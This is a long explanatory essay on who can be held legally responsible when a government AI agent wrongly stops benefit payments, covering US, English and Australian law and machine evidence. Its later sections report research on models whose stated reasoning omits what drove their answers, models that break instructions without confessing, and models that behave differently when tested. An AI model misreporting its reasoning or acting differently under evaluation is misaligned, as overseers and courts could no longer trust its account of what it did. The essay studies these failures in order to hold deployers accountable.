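American courts normally judge an agency's action on the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it acted. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they also hold the agency to the reasons it gave at the time. These rules could work well in challenges to an agent's decisions. If the letters give an unanswered inquiry as the reason for each stop, the agency's lawyers cannot later substitute a better reason.

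Finding out what an official was thinking is much harder, because courts do not probe an official's mental processes any more than they would a judge's. This rule comes from a long dispute over the fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. In 1936, in the first *Morgan* ruling to interpret the duty to decide, the Supreme Court held that where a statute required a full hearing, the official who decided had to consider the evidence personally, or in its words, "the one who decides must hear". The traders' lawyers then questioned the agriculture secretary about how much of the record he had read. In 1941 the Court held that this questioning should never have happened.

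The two rulings have always been in tension, because an official must consider the evidence but a claimant usually may not ask whether he did. If an agent decided her case, the claimant would not need to ask, because the agency's own description of its process would establish that no official had considered it. If the statute required an official to consider it, she might win more easily than if a caseworker had skimmed the file and could not be made to admit it.

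The 1941 rule has an exception for a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. It mattered in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The commerce secretary said he was responding to a request from the Justice Department, which wanted the data to protect minority voters. Emails and testimony from officials indicated that he had wanted the question long before and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the matter back.

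An agent would make the bad-faith exception harder to use. An official acts in bad faith when the reason he gives is not his real one, and in the census case the evidence of this came largely from people the official had enlisted. If a president or minister gave an agent a lawful-sounding goal while hoping for an unlawful result, the agent's reasons might match its instructions perfectly. The bad faith would lie with the person who wrote the instructions, and the 1941 rule would shield that person's thinking from inquiry until the claimant found evidence elsewhere.

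### What a court can do once it has attributed the act

Attribution gives the claimant a defendant. A court can annul the stop and order the authority to decide again without settling who, if anyone, was to blame. Where automation has affected many people, one judgment can expose the same error in thousands of cases. Sales expects courts to be pragmatic about those other cases, and thinks they may have to make orders that do justice to the parties but give the authority time to repair a generally effective system instead of scrapping it. People who did not sue might therefore have to wait. In Britain they normally have only three months to bring their own claim, though Sales thinks courts should extend the deadline more readily for opaque systems.

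A court can also demand some explanation from the authority. British judges seldom hear witnesses in these cases and rely on the duty of candour, which requires a public body to disclose the relevant facts and its reasoning. Sales suggests that where a system shows signs of a wider fault, courts could shift the burden to the authority to explain how the system works and what it has done. He also suggests that judges should be cautious about reasons an authority produces after the decision, especially if the accountable official cannot explain why the system reached its result.

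That last situation would be normal with an agent. An official would have to piece together a witness statement from the log, and it would count as the Secretary of State's explanation in the same way that the stop counted as the Secretary of State's decision. The woman in hospital could win her case, recover her missed payments and hold a judgment against a minister, but no official would have thought about her silence until one had to write the statement defending the stop.

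## Can any individual be sued, prosecuted or dismissed for what an agent did?

A judgment against the minister would restore the hospital patient's payments, but no official would lose money, go to prison or be dismissed as a result. If the patient fell behind on her rent in the meantime, she may want compensation from whoever caused it, and some of the other 1,199 people may want somebody punished. Most legal ways of holding an individual responsible depend on what that person did, knew or intended. Officials who set a goal and left the rest to an AI agent did very little in any one claimant's case and knew very little about it.

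### Suing over a federal employee's mistake

If the benefits agency belonged to the US federal government, the claimants' lawyers would probably start with the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which a court can award damages. Before the Act, people injured by federal employees usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill compensating them. The Act lets injured people sue the United States for a wrongful act by an "employee of the Government" in the course of the job (Contino and Kuersten, *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, 2023).

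An AI agent is not an employee under the Act, because the definition covers only people, including soldiers and others who act for an agency in an official capacity. The claimants would therefore have to base their claim on something a human did, such as launching the agent without testing how it treated people who could not reply. They could not argue only that the agent was dangerous, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the Act does not allow strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

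Government lawyers commonly argue that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover "institutional or systemic" torts, according to Democracy Forward's *Responding to the Government's Common Arguments in FTCA Litigation* (2025), a guide for claimants' lawyers. Some courts have refused to let the government recast claims this way when the claimants pointed to the actions of individual employees. Claimants can easily do that when a caseworker closed the file. When one official wrote an agent's goal, another set its permissions and somebody else skipped the tests, the failure looks much more like the whole agency's.

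A contractor's involvement would make the claim even harder. The government is not liable for a contractor's torts unless it controls the contractor's day-to-day work. Courts have typically treated nurse anaesthetists in federal hospitals as employees because a surgeon or anaesthesiologist directs them, and doctors as contractors because they work independently. By the same reasoning, the more independently a contractor's agent works, the more easily the government could disclaim liability for the agent's mistakes. The government would still be liable for its own employees' negligence, and the contractor's liability is a separate matter.

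The Act also excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if an official abused the discretion. This exception covers only conduct that involves judgement or choice of a kind that policy considerations can guide. Decisions about whether to use an agent, how much to spend on checking it and how many errors to tolerate would probably qualify. The agent's own rule about silence might qualify too, because the exception covers the discretion of "a federal agency" as well as an employee's. The claimants could object that nobody had weighed the policy behind that rule. But in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) the Supreme Court looked at whether a choice was open to policy analysis, not at what the official had in mind. The absence of human thought may therefore make no difference under the Act, although in Australia it might mean that there was no decision at all.

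The exception does not protect an employee who breaks a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a claimant who said he had caught polio from a vaccine could sue because regulators had allegedly licensed it without first receiving the legally required test data. The 1,200 people would have a similar argument if a binding regulation required officials to test an agent before it stopped any payments, but not if guidance only recommended testing.

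Plain carelessness may also fall outside the exception. Democracy Forward cites a federal court in New York that refused to treat an official's "lazy or careless failure" to perform discretionary duties as a policy choice. The government might therefore have to pay damages if a manager forgot to read the test report, but might not if the manager deliberately skipped testing to save money.

The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) describes a lawsuit over a 2017 FBI raid on the wrong house near Atlanta. A GPS device had directed officers there, and they broke down the door, set off a flash-bang grenade and held members of a family at gunpoint. In June 2025 the Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit but left a lower court to decide whether the discretionary function exception blocked it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, doubted that the exception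 protected choices like the officers'. The family did not need to blame the GPS device, because people had followed it without checking the address, but in the benefits example no person had that role.

Even if a claim succeeded, no individual would have to pay. The United States is the only defendant, the money comes from a standing fund, and the government cannot recover it from the careless employee. Contino and Kuersten point out that employees generally stay protected even when an exception prevents the victim from recovering anything from the government. If the payments were Social Security benefits, a provision of the Social Security Act would probably also block the claim.

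### Constitutional claims against officials personally

The protection for federal employees does not cover constitutional violations. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal narcotics officers personally over an unlawful search of his home. The benefits claimants could argue that officials had deprived them of property without due process of law.

The US Supreme Court has considered a similar claim about decisions made by humans. After Congress required regular reviews of disability benefits in 1980, people who had lost theirs sued two federal policymakers and one from Arizona for adopting allegedly illegal policies. They sought damages for emotional distress and for going without necessities. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Court refused to allow the claim because Congress had provided other meaningful, if incomplete, remedies. The Justice Department noted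 in its brief that the claimants had got their benefits back in full through administrative review. A working appeals system would probably protect whoever launched the benefits agent from damages too. The Court has since become even less willing to allow *Bivens* claims, as it showed in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022).

Claimants have a better chance if a state or county runs the programme. Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights. People can also use it to sue contractors that perform government functions, according to *The Blueprint for a Civil Rights Lawsuit against Government Surveillance Contractors* (2026).

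Under both *Bivens* and Section 1983, supervisors answer only for their own conduct. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), in which a Muslim man detained after the September 11 attacks sued the attorney general and the director of the FBI. A claimant must show that each official's own actions violated the Constitution. For a discrimination claim, the official must have acted with a discriminatory purpose, and knowing about a subordinate's discrimination is not enough.

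The *Iqbal* rule shifts a claim over a caseworker's decision from the agency head to the caseworker, but when an agent makes the decision, the only people left to sue are supervisors of some kind. A claimant can still succeed against an official who wrote an unlawful criterion into the instructions, as Justin Fox did when he asked ChatGPT to look for DEI in humanities grants. It is much harder to show that an official violated the Constitution by telling an agent to stop payments to people who no longer qualify, because that goal is lawful.

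Officials also have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about. *Constitutional Torts and the Problem of Government Policy* shows how hard this standard is to meet with a 2009 case in which a school official received immunity for the strip search of a thirteen-year-old girl. The right to a hearing before losing welfare payments has been clear since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), although for disability benefits a full hearing can come after payments stop. But the benefits agent did send letters and answer objections, so an official could argue that no court had decided whether an exchange with software counts as a hearing. The first people to sue might lose for that reason.

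Michigan's experience with a less capable system suggests that officials cannot always count on immunity. From 2013 the state used software called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, often without human review. When the agency later rechecked more than 22,000 of those cases, it found no fraud in about 93%. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit against several agency officials continue, refusing them immunity at that early stage because the right to notice and a chance to respond was clearly established. In 2022 the state, rather than any official, agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action.

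Counties have no qualified immunity, but they are liable only for their own policies or customs. An agent's rule that affects thousands of people looks like a policy, but claimants would have to trace it to an official with policymaking authority, who may never have read it. *Bidding Farewell to Constitutional Torts* argues for wider municipal liability and more *Bivens* claims while defending the main outlines of qualified immunity. Wider municipal liability would help victims get compensation without exposing many more officials to personal liability.

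Even officials who lose such cases rarely pay the damages themselves. Joanna Schwartz, in *Police Indemnification* (2014), found that police officers in the departments she studied personally paid about 0.02% of the money claimants received in civil rights cases, and their employers paid nearly all the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues list immunity and indemnification among the rules that may need to change as the executive branch adopts AI.

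### Misfeasance in England and Australia

English negligence law gives benefit claimants little help. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that an official who had wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, partly because, much as in *Chilicky*, the claimant could appeal.

The main personal claim against an official is for misfeasance in public office, a tort that requires bad faith, so carelessness, however serious, is not enough. The House of Lords set out its two forms in *Three Rivers*, a case that depositors in a collapsed bank brought against the Bank of England. In the first, an official uses public power in order to injure someone. In the second, an official acts unlawfully, either knowing that the act is unlawful and will probably cause harm, or suspecting both and not caring. Australian law similarly requires bad faith.

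A minister who had read that the agent made mistakes in 3% of cases would know that some people would probably suffer. The claimants would still have to prove that the minister knew or suspected that the stops were unlawful. That would be harder because the law on whether ministers may use agents at all is unsettled, so the minister could honestly have believed that it was allowed. A memo from the department's lawyers warning that it was not allowed could therefore matter more to the claim than the agent's action log.

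Internal legal advice changed the prospects of claims over Australia's Robodebt scheme. When Justice Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he thought a massive "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. A royal commission then questioned ministers and officials and examined internal documents, including legal advice from 2014 that the proposed method was unlawful. It concluded in 2023 that elements of misfeasance appeared to be present. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle an appeal that alleged misfeasance. What the inquiry learned about individuals helped the claimants, but taxpayers again provided the money.

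### When would a prosecution succeed?

Stopping a benefit by mistake is not in itself a crime, so prosecutors would first need to find an offence that fits. The most likely one in US federal law is wilfully depriving someone of a constitutional right by misusing official power. England has the offence of misconduct in public office, which covers wilful neglect or wrongdoing serious enough to amount to an abuse of the public's trust.

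Intent is difficult to prove against a minister who set only a goal, because prosecutors usually infer it from a person's orders and conversations. If the minister had told caseworkers to ignore letters from hospitals, one of them could testify to it. But an instruction to stop payments to people who no longer qualify is not evidence that the minister wished to harm anyone who does, and the minister had no reason to discuss hospital letters with the agent.

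Recklessness is easier to prove because it requires only that a person recognised a serious risk and took it without good reason. A manager's email warning about hospital patients could show that the minister recognised the risk. The 3% error rate would not prove recklessness on its own, because every large benefits programme makes mistakes. Prosecutors would have to show that the minister had no good reason to accept this rate, perhaps because caseworkers made far fewer errors and nothing required such speed.

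A minister who avoids warnings may still be liable, because American courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required that the person believe a fact to be highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A minister who never thought about errors would not meet this test, but one who suspected that the agent was cutting off eligible people and cancelled an audit to avoid confirming it probably would.

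| What the minister knew and did | Careless? | Misfeasance? | Criminally reckless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sound test report showing fewer errors than caseworkers make | Probably not | No | No |
| Never asked whether anyone had tested the agent | Probably | Only if the minister suspected illegality and harm | Only if the minister recognised the risk |
| Read a warning about hospital patients and went ahead without good reason | Yes | Only if the minister also suspected illegality | Yes, if an offence covers the harm |
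| Suspected serious errors and cancelled the audit | Yes | Probably, if the minister also suspected illegality | Probably, if an offence covers the harm |

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using the AI system as evidence about the people behind it. The system's objectives may reveal their purpose, its risk logs what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards how much care they took. If the agent had logged that unanswered letters were weak evidence and nobody had acted on the warning, the entry could help prove negligence. But the proposal mainly concerns developers, and such evidence often shows only what a person ought to have known. To convict a minister of recklessness, prosecutors would normally have to show that the warning had reached the minister.

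### Presidential immunity and pardons

US presidents have additional protection. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons. They have at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts and none for unofficial ones. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that a charge would pose no danger of intruding on the authority and functions of the executive branch.

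Courts are not allowed to consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. An order to a federal agency to stop benefits would almost certainly count as official, even if the president secretly wanted to punish a region that had voted for an opponent. Presidents have also had absolute immunity from damages claims over their official acts since *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982).

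This immunity does not cover the people who carry out a president's orders, so a later administration could still prosecute them. The president can remove much of that threat with a pardon, though only for federal crimes and only after the official has committed them. Pardons also have drawbacks for the president, because they draw attention to the person who may have broken the law, and someone who no longer risks prosecution can't use the right against self-incrimination to avoid testifying.

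An AI agent cannot be prosecuted and so needs no pardon, but a person still has to launch it. A president who once needed the cooperation of hundreds of officials might now need only one loyal aide to launch the agent, and a pardon for that aide.

### Losing office

Dismissal, impeachment and resignation can follow without proof that anyone intended harm. A superior can dismiss an official for failing to supervise an agent, and a US president can dismiss a cabinet secretary for almost any reason. This makes dismissal the easiest sanction to apply when agents carry out a policy from start to finish. But the leader or a senior subordinate usually decides whom to dismiss, so a minister could remove the manager who launched the agent and keep the adviser who had insisted on speed.

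Officials who leave government can also escape discipline. In 2024 an Australian inquiry found that twelve current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had breached the public service code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. The government could not penalise those who had already left. A code of conduct could also be used to discipline someone who deployed an AI agent without testing it, but only if that person was still employed when the investigation ended.

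Congress can remove a president or cabinet secretary by impeachment. The Constitution requires "high crimes and misdemeanors", but most scholars agree this includes serious abuses of office that are not crimes. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but removal requires two-thirds of the Senate, which has never removed a president. Congress could treat the reckless use of an agent as an abuse of office without proving who wrote the rule about silence, but removing a president would require many votes from the president's own party.

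In parliamentary systems, a minister can lose office when parliament or the prime minister loses confidence in them. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Nobody had to prove that the prime minister, Mark Rutte, had intended the false accusations. His party won the most seats at the election two months later, and he led the next government.

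### Judging the deployer by an objective standard

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people who deploy AI systems to objective standards, instead of searching for intentions that the systems do not have. These standards compare what happened with what a reasonable person would have done. Drawing on the rules for employers, they argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

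A careful caseworker would probably have tried to reach the hospital patient before treating her silence as proof. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the agent's failure to do so could count against whoever deployed it, regardless of that person's state of mind. Blycha and colleagues reject the likely defence that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. A person can be negligent if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if exactly how it happened was not, so an agent's known unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. They conclude that a responsible public official could not authorise such an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked.

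*Operational Agency* also applies a formula from a 1947 American case, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a ten-minute check of each file costs $8 and a wrongful stop costs the claimant $1,000. With a 3% error rate, the expected loss is $30 a file. Checking is worthwhile even if it catches only a third of the mistakes, because it then prevents $10 of expected loss for $8. Expense would be a poor excuse for skipping the check.

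An objective standard leaves governments with the defences they already have. A human caseworker who mishandled the same file would owe no duty of care in England, and in the United States the discretionary function exception might apply. Treating the agent like a caseworker would give the claimants a clear standard of care, but perhaps no court would enforce it.

### Making the state pay

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did nothing wrong. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that scholars have proposed extending this rule to AI by analogy. A government would then pay for its agent's mistakes, and claimants would not have to find a careless official. This would suit the hospital patient better than a claim against a manager who could not afford to compensate 1,200 people.

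Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the law of principals and agents to decide when the people behind an AI agent should be liable. Blycha and colleagues, discussing the proposal, explain that a principal's liability traditionally depends on control, which could encourage operators to give up control of their agents to avoid liability. Kolt would therefore allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Under this test, a government that chose the agent, set its permissions and can raise taxes would bear much of the liability, even if its officials did little to supervise the work.

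The recent debate has focused on companies. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the liability gaps especially serious for model developers. Suing the developer would do little for someone whose complaint is that the agency chose a bad goal or skipped its own checks. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) addresses that complaint more directly, calling for enforceable accountability when agencies use AI, whether they run it themselves or a vendor does.

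Damages would have an uncertain effect on a government's behaviour. A company that pays compensation loses profit, but a minister loses nothing personally when the treasury pays. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond more to political consequences than to financial ones. State liability would therefore compensate people more reliably than it would discipline the person who launched the agent.

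### Treating the minister like a commander

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes they did not order. They are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, sets a narrower test for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

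Legislators could adapt this rule to AI agents. A minister would be liable if they had effective control of an agent, ignored clear signs of unlawful harm, and did not stop it. Command responsibility could not apply as it stands, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime and software cannot form criminal intent. A new offence would have to refer to unlawful harm instead of a subordinate's crime.

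Distance would be a weaker excuse for officials overseeing AI agents than for military commanders. In 2018 the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not sufficiently considered the limits on what a remote commander could do. A minister in another city can stop an agent with one instruction if the agency has kept a working way to switch it off.

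According to Blycha and colleagues, Australian defence department policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for the actions and outcomes of each function that uses AI, and officers must document any transfer of that accountability. This makes it easier to find the person in charge, but a court would still need an offence or a tort before it could punish that person or award damages.

### Is it fair to punish someone who did nothing wrong?

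The main objection to these proposals is that they could punish people who are not at fault. A minister who tested the agent and reduced mistakes could still face a penalty for those that remained. Capable people might then refuse the job, or officials might reject agents that would make fewer mistakes than caseworkers. The penalty might also fall on a junior scapegoat.

One reply is that most of the proposals do require fault, though not intent to cause the particular harm. Liability under Ayres and Balkin's standard depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and under command responsibility superiors are punished for failing to act. Vicarious liability requires no fault by the employer, but it makes the state pay without convicting anyone of a crime. Losing a ministerial post is different from going to prison, because nobody has a right to remain a minister.

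American food and drug law can already hold executives criminally liable for violations they did not personally commit. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. Park had delegated sanitation to others and had not meant to break the law. He was fined $250. The Court held that executives with the power to prevent such violations must look for them and correct them, but it allowed a defence for those who were powerless to do so. Under a similar rule, a minister who chose an agent and kept the authority to switch it off would have difficulty claiming to be powerless.

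## Can the agent be questioned in place of a witness?

Most claims against individual officials depend on what they knew, and lawyers find that out largely by questioning people. If a caseworker had stopped the hospital patient's payments, her lawyer could have asked the caseworker why silence counted as proof. When an AI agent makes the decision, there is no caseworker to question, but the software and a record of what it did may still exist.

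An inquiry could read the action log, re-run the agent on the patient's file or an altered copy, or ask the agent why it stopped her payments. These methods can give different answers. The log might contain a line written at the time, such as "no reply after 14 days, treat as ineligible". If the agent were re-run 100 times, it might stop her payments in 70 of them. An explanation requested from the agent months later would be written then, not retrieved from a record. The underlying model usually keeps no memory of the case, so it has to infer a likely reason from the log, much as an outsider would.

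Some older programs could explain their decisions more reliably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, mentions MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with its own explanation system. MYCIN could list the hand-written rules it had applied, so its explanation came from the same rules as its decision. A language model has no such list to draw on when it explains a decision.

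### The case for machines as witnesses

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who turns down a job applicant may lie about the reason, forget it or never have been aware of it. If the law makes a company keep its algorithm, the data behind it and a record of the objective its designers chose, investigators can examine them years later. They can also change an applicant's race or sex in the data, run the algorithm again and see whether the result changes.

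That work is mainly about algorithms that score or rank people. The designers of such algorithms have to specify exactly what to predict. Investigators have less to read when an agent's goal is one line of English, but they can still test the agent.

In the benefits example, an investigator could take 1,000 files in which the claimant had not answered the letter and the agent had stopped the payments, then change the files and run the agent on them again. Suppose adding a reply to each file cuts the number of stops to 50, while adding a record of a hospital stay instead cuts it only to 900. The investigator would learn that the missing reply caused most of the stops and that the agent gave little weight to being in hospital. Changing only surnames or postcodes would show whether those mattered too. A caseworker could not supply this evidence, because nobody can decide the same file repeatedly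 without remembering it.

The test would not show why the minister chose the goal. Suppose it showed that the agent stopped more payments in a region that had voted against the government. The minister might have wanted this, or might never have known. An aide might have tried ten wordings of the goal on old files and picked the one that stopped the most payments in that region. Re-running the final wording would reproduce the effect, but only logs of the earlier trials or someone's testimony could reveal how the aide chose it. A claimant who must prove a discriminatory purpose, as American constitutional law requires, would still need that evidence.

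### Why a re-run may not settle what happened

The same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that its explanations can vary too. If the agent stops the patient's payments in 70 of 100 re-runs, the true rate is probably between about 61% and 79%. A thousand re-runs would narrow the margin to about three percentage points either way. Re-runs measure how often the agent tends to stop the payments, but they cannot prove what caused it to stop them in her actual case.

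Investigators would also have to recreate the agent's situation. If it changed its criteria halfway through the 40,000 files, they would need its instructions and stored notes as they were when it reached her file. They would also need old copies of the databases, because a live register would now show that she had been in hospital.

The model may no longer be available by the time investigators want to question it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its service about a year after releasing it, while Australia's royal commission on Robodebt reported more than seven years after the scheme began. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise does not give a foreign court the right to run them. An agency can avoid the problem by using a model with downloadable weights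 and storing a copy.

Software can also behave differently when it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their pollution while the tests lasted. Language models sometimes write that they are being evaluated, so an agent might treat hospital patients more carefully in a court-ordered test than it did in January. Using realistic files and the original tools would reduce this risk but probably not remove it.

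### Do models' explanations match what drove their answers?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as a chain of thought. If this text reliably showed what led to the answer, an inquiry could read the reason for each stop in the log. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" when it matches what produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed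 explanation was not a sign of honesty.

Results since then vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning text but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. An inquiry that received the agent's letters but not its reasoning text could therefore miss most of the useful admissions.

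These percentages are somewhat uncertain because different ways of classifying the same answers changed the overall rate by up to 12.9 points in Young's study. Newer models are also less likely to follow planted hints, which leaves fewer cases to measure.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes gave contradictory answers to paired questions, for example that each of two rivers is longer than the other, and produced a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. Claude did badly on the hint test and well on this one, so a single score is weak evidence of how far to trust a model's explanations.

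#### Training a model to confess

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train a model to admit misconduct. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a second text on whether it had followed its instructions. The training rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model gained nothing by hiding a shortcut. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those without misconduct, so the share of misconduct that went unconfessed was higher.

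OpenAI attributed many of the missed confessions to genuine confusion. The benefits agent might fail in the same way. If asked whether it had stopped payments only to people who no longer qualified, it would probably say yes, because it had treated silence as proof that they didn't qualify. A confession is therefore less useful when an agent has made up a bad rule than when it has broken an existing one.

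#### Can an explanation predict the next decision?

A different test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran it on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which their developers have since replaced with newer ones. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

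score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 0.3. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so every model's explanations helped.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The best models misled the predictors about 6% of the time. Nobody has tested whether that rate applies to the benefits agent, but if it did, about 2,400 of the agent's 40,000 letters would give a reason that misled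 readers about how it would treat a similar claimant.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This is some evidence that models can use information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the small gap also suggests that an auditor's software could explain the agent's decisions nearly as well as the agent could.

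An inquiry could use the method in Rastogi's (2026) *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* When a model gave a missing fact as its reason for rejecting a candidate, Rastogi added the fact to the candidate's profile and asked again. Similarly, if the agent's letter to the patient gave a missing form as the reason for stopping her payments, an investigator could add the form to her file and see whether the payments continued. In one of Rastogi's experiments, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but another experiment, with different models, found no clear effect. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the fact was already in the profile. The models were small, so larger ones may do better.

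#### What models can report about themselves

Asking the agent what it would have done with a different file is a poor substitute for giving it that file. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided with a different input. Giving a model access to a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the altered input produced the true answer.

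Some research suggests that AI models have a limited ability to introspect. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses Lindsey's strict criteria for introspection, which exclude reports that a model infers from its own earlier output. An agent that explains a January decision by reading its log in March does not meet these criteria.

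Apparent introspection can have a simpler explanation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses models that seemed able to report their "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Similarly, an agent instructed to be careful might report that it had treated the patient's file carefully, whether or not it had.

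Training may improve this. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards models for reasoning that lets another model predict their answers to altered questions. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained to explain themselves described their own changed behaviour better than did the fixed examples they had learned from. The November review concludes that privileged access to a model's own workings is currently possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

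People are unreliable about their own reasons too, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on this point. In one of their experiments from the 1970s, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen for quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. The caseworker might be just as wrong about why she closed a file. The agent's advantage is that an investigator can check its explanation by experiment.

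### How courts treat machine evidence

Courts test human witnesses mainly through the oath and cross-examination. Neither works well on software, which cannot fear a perjury charge. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth argued that courts should still test a machine's credibility because its output, like a person's statement, can be false, ambiguous or mistaken. She proposed methods that suit machines better, such as giving the other side access to the software before trial, disclosing its earlier results and known errors, and sometimes calling the people who designed or operated it to testify.

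The US federal judiciary has been considering a narrower rule. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule against hearsay probably does not cover AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". The committee responded with Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

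Some commenters feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that courts already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as independent tests.

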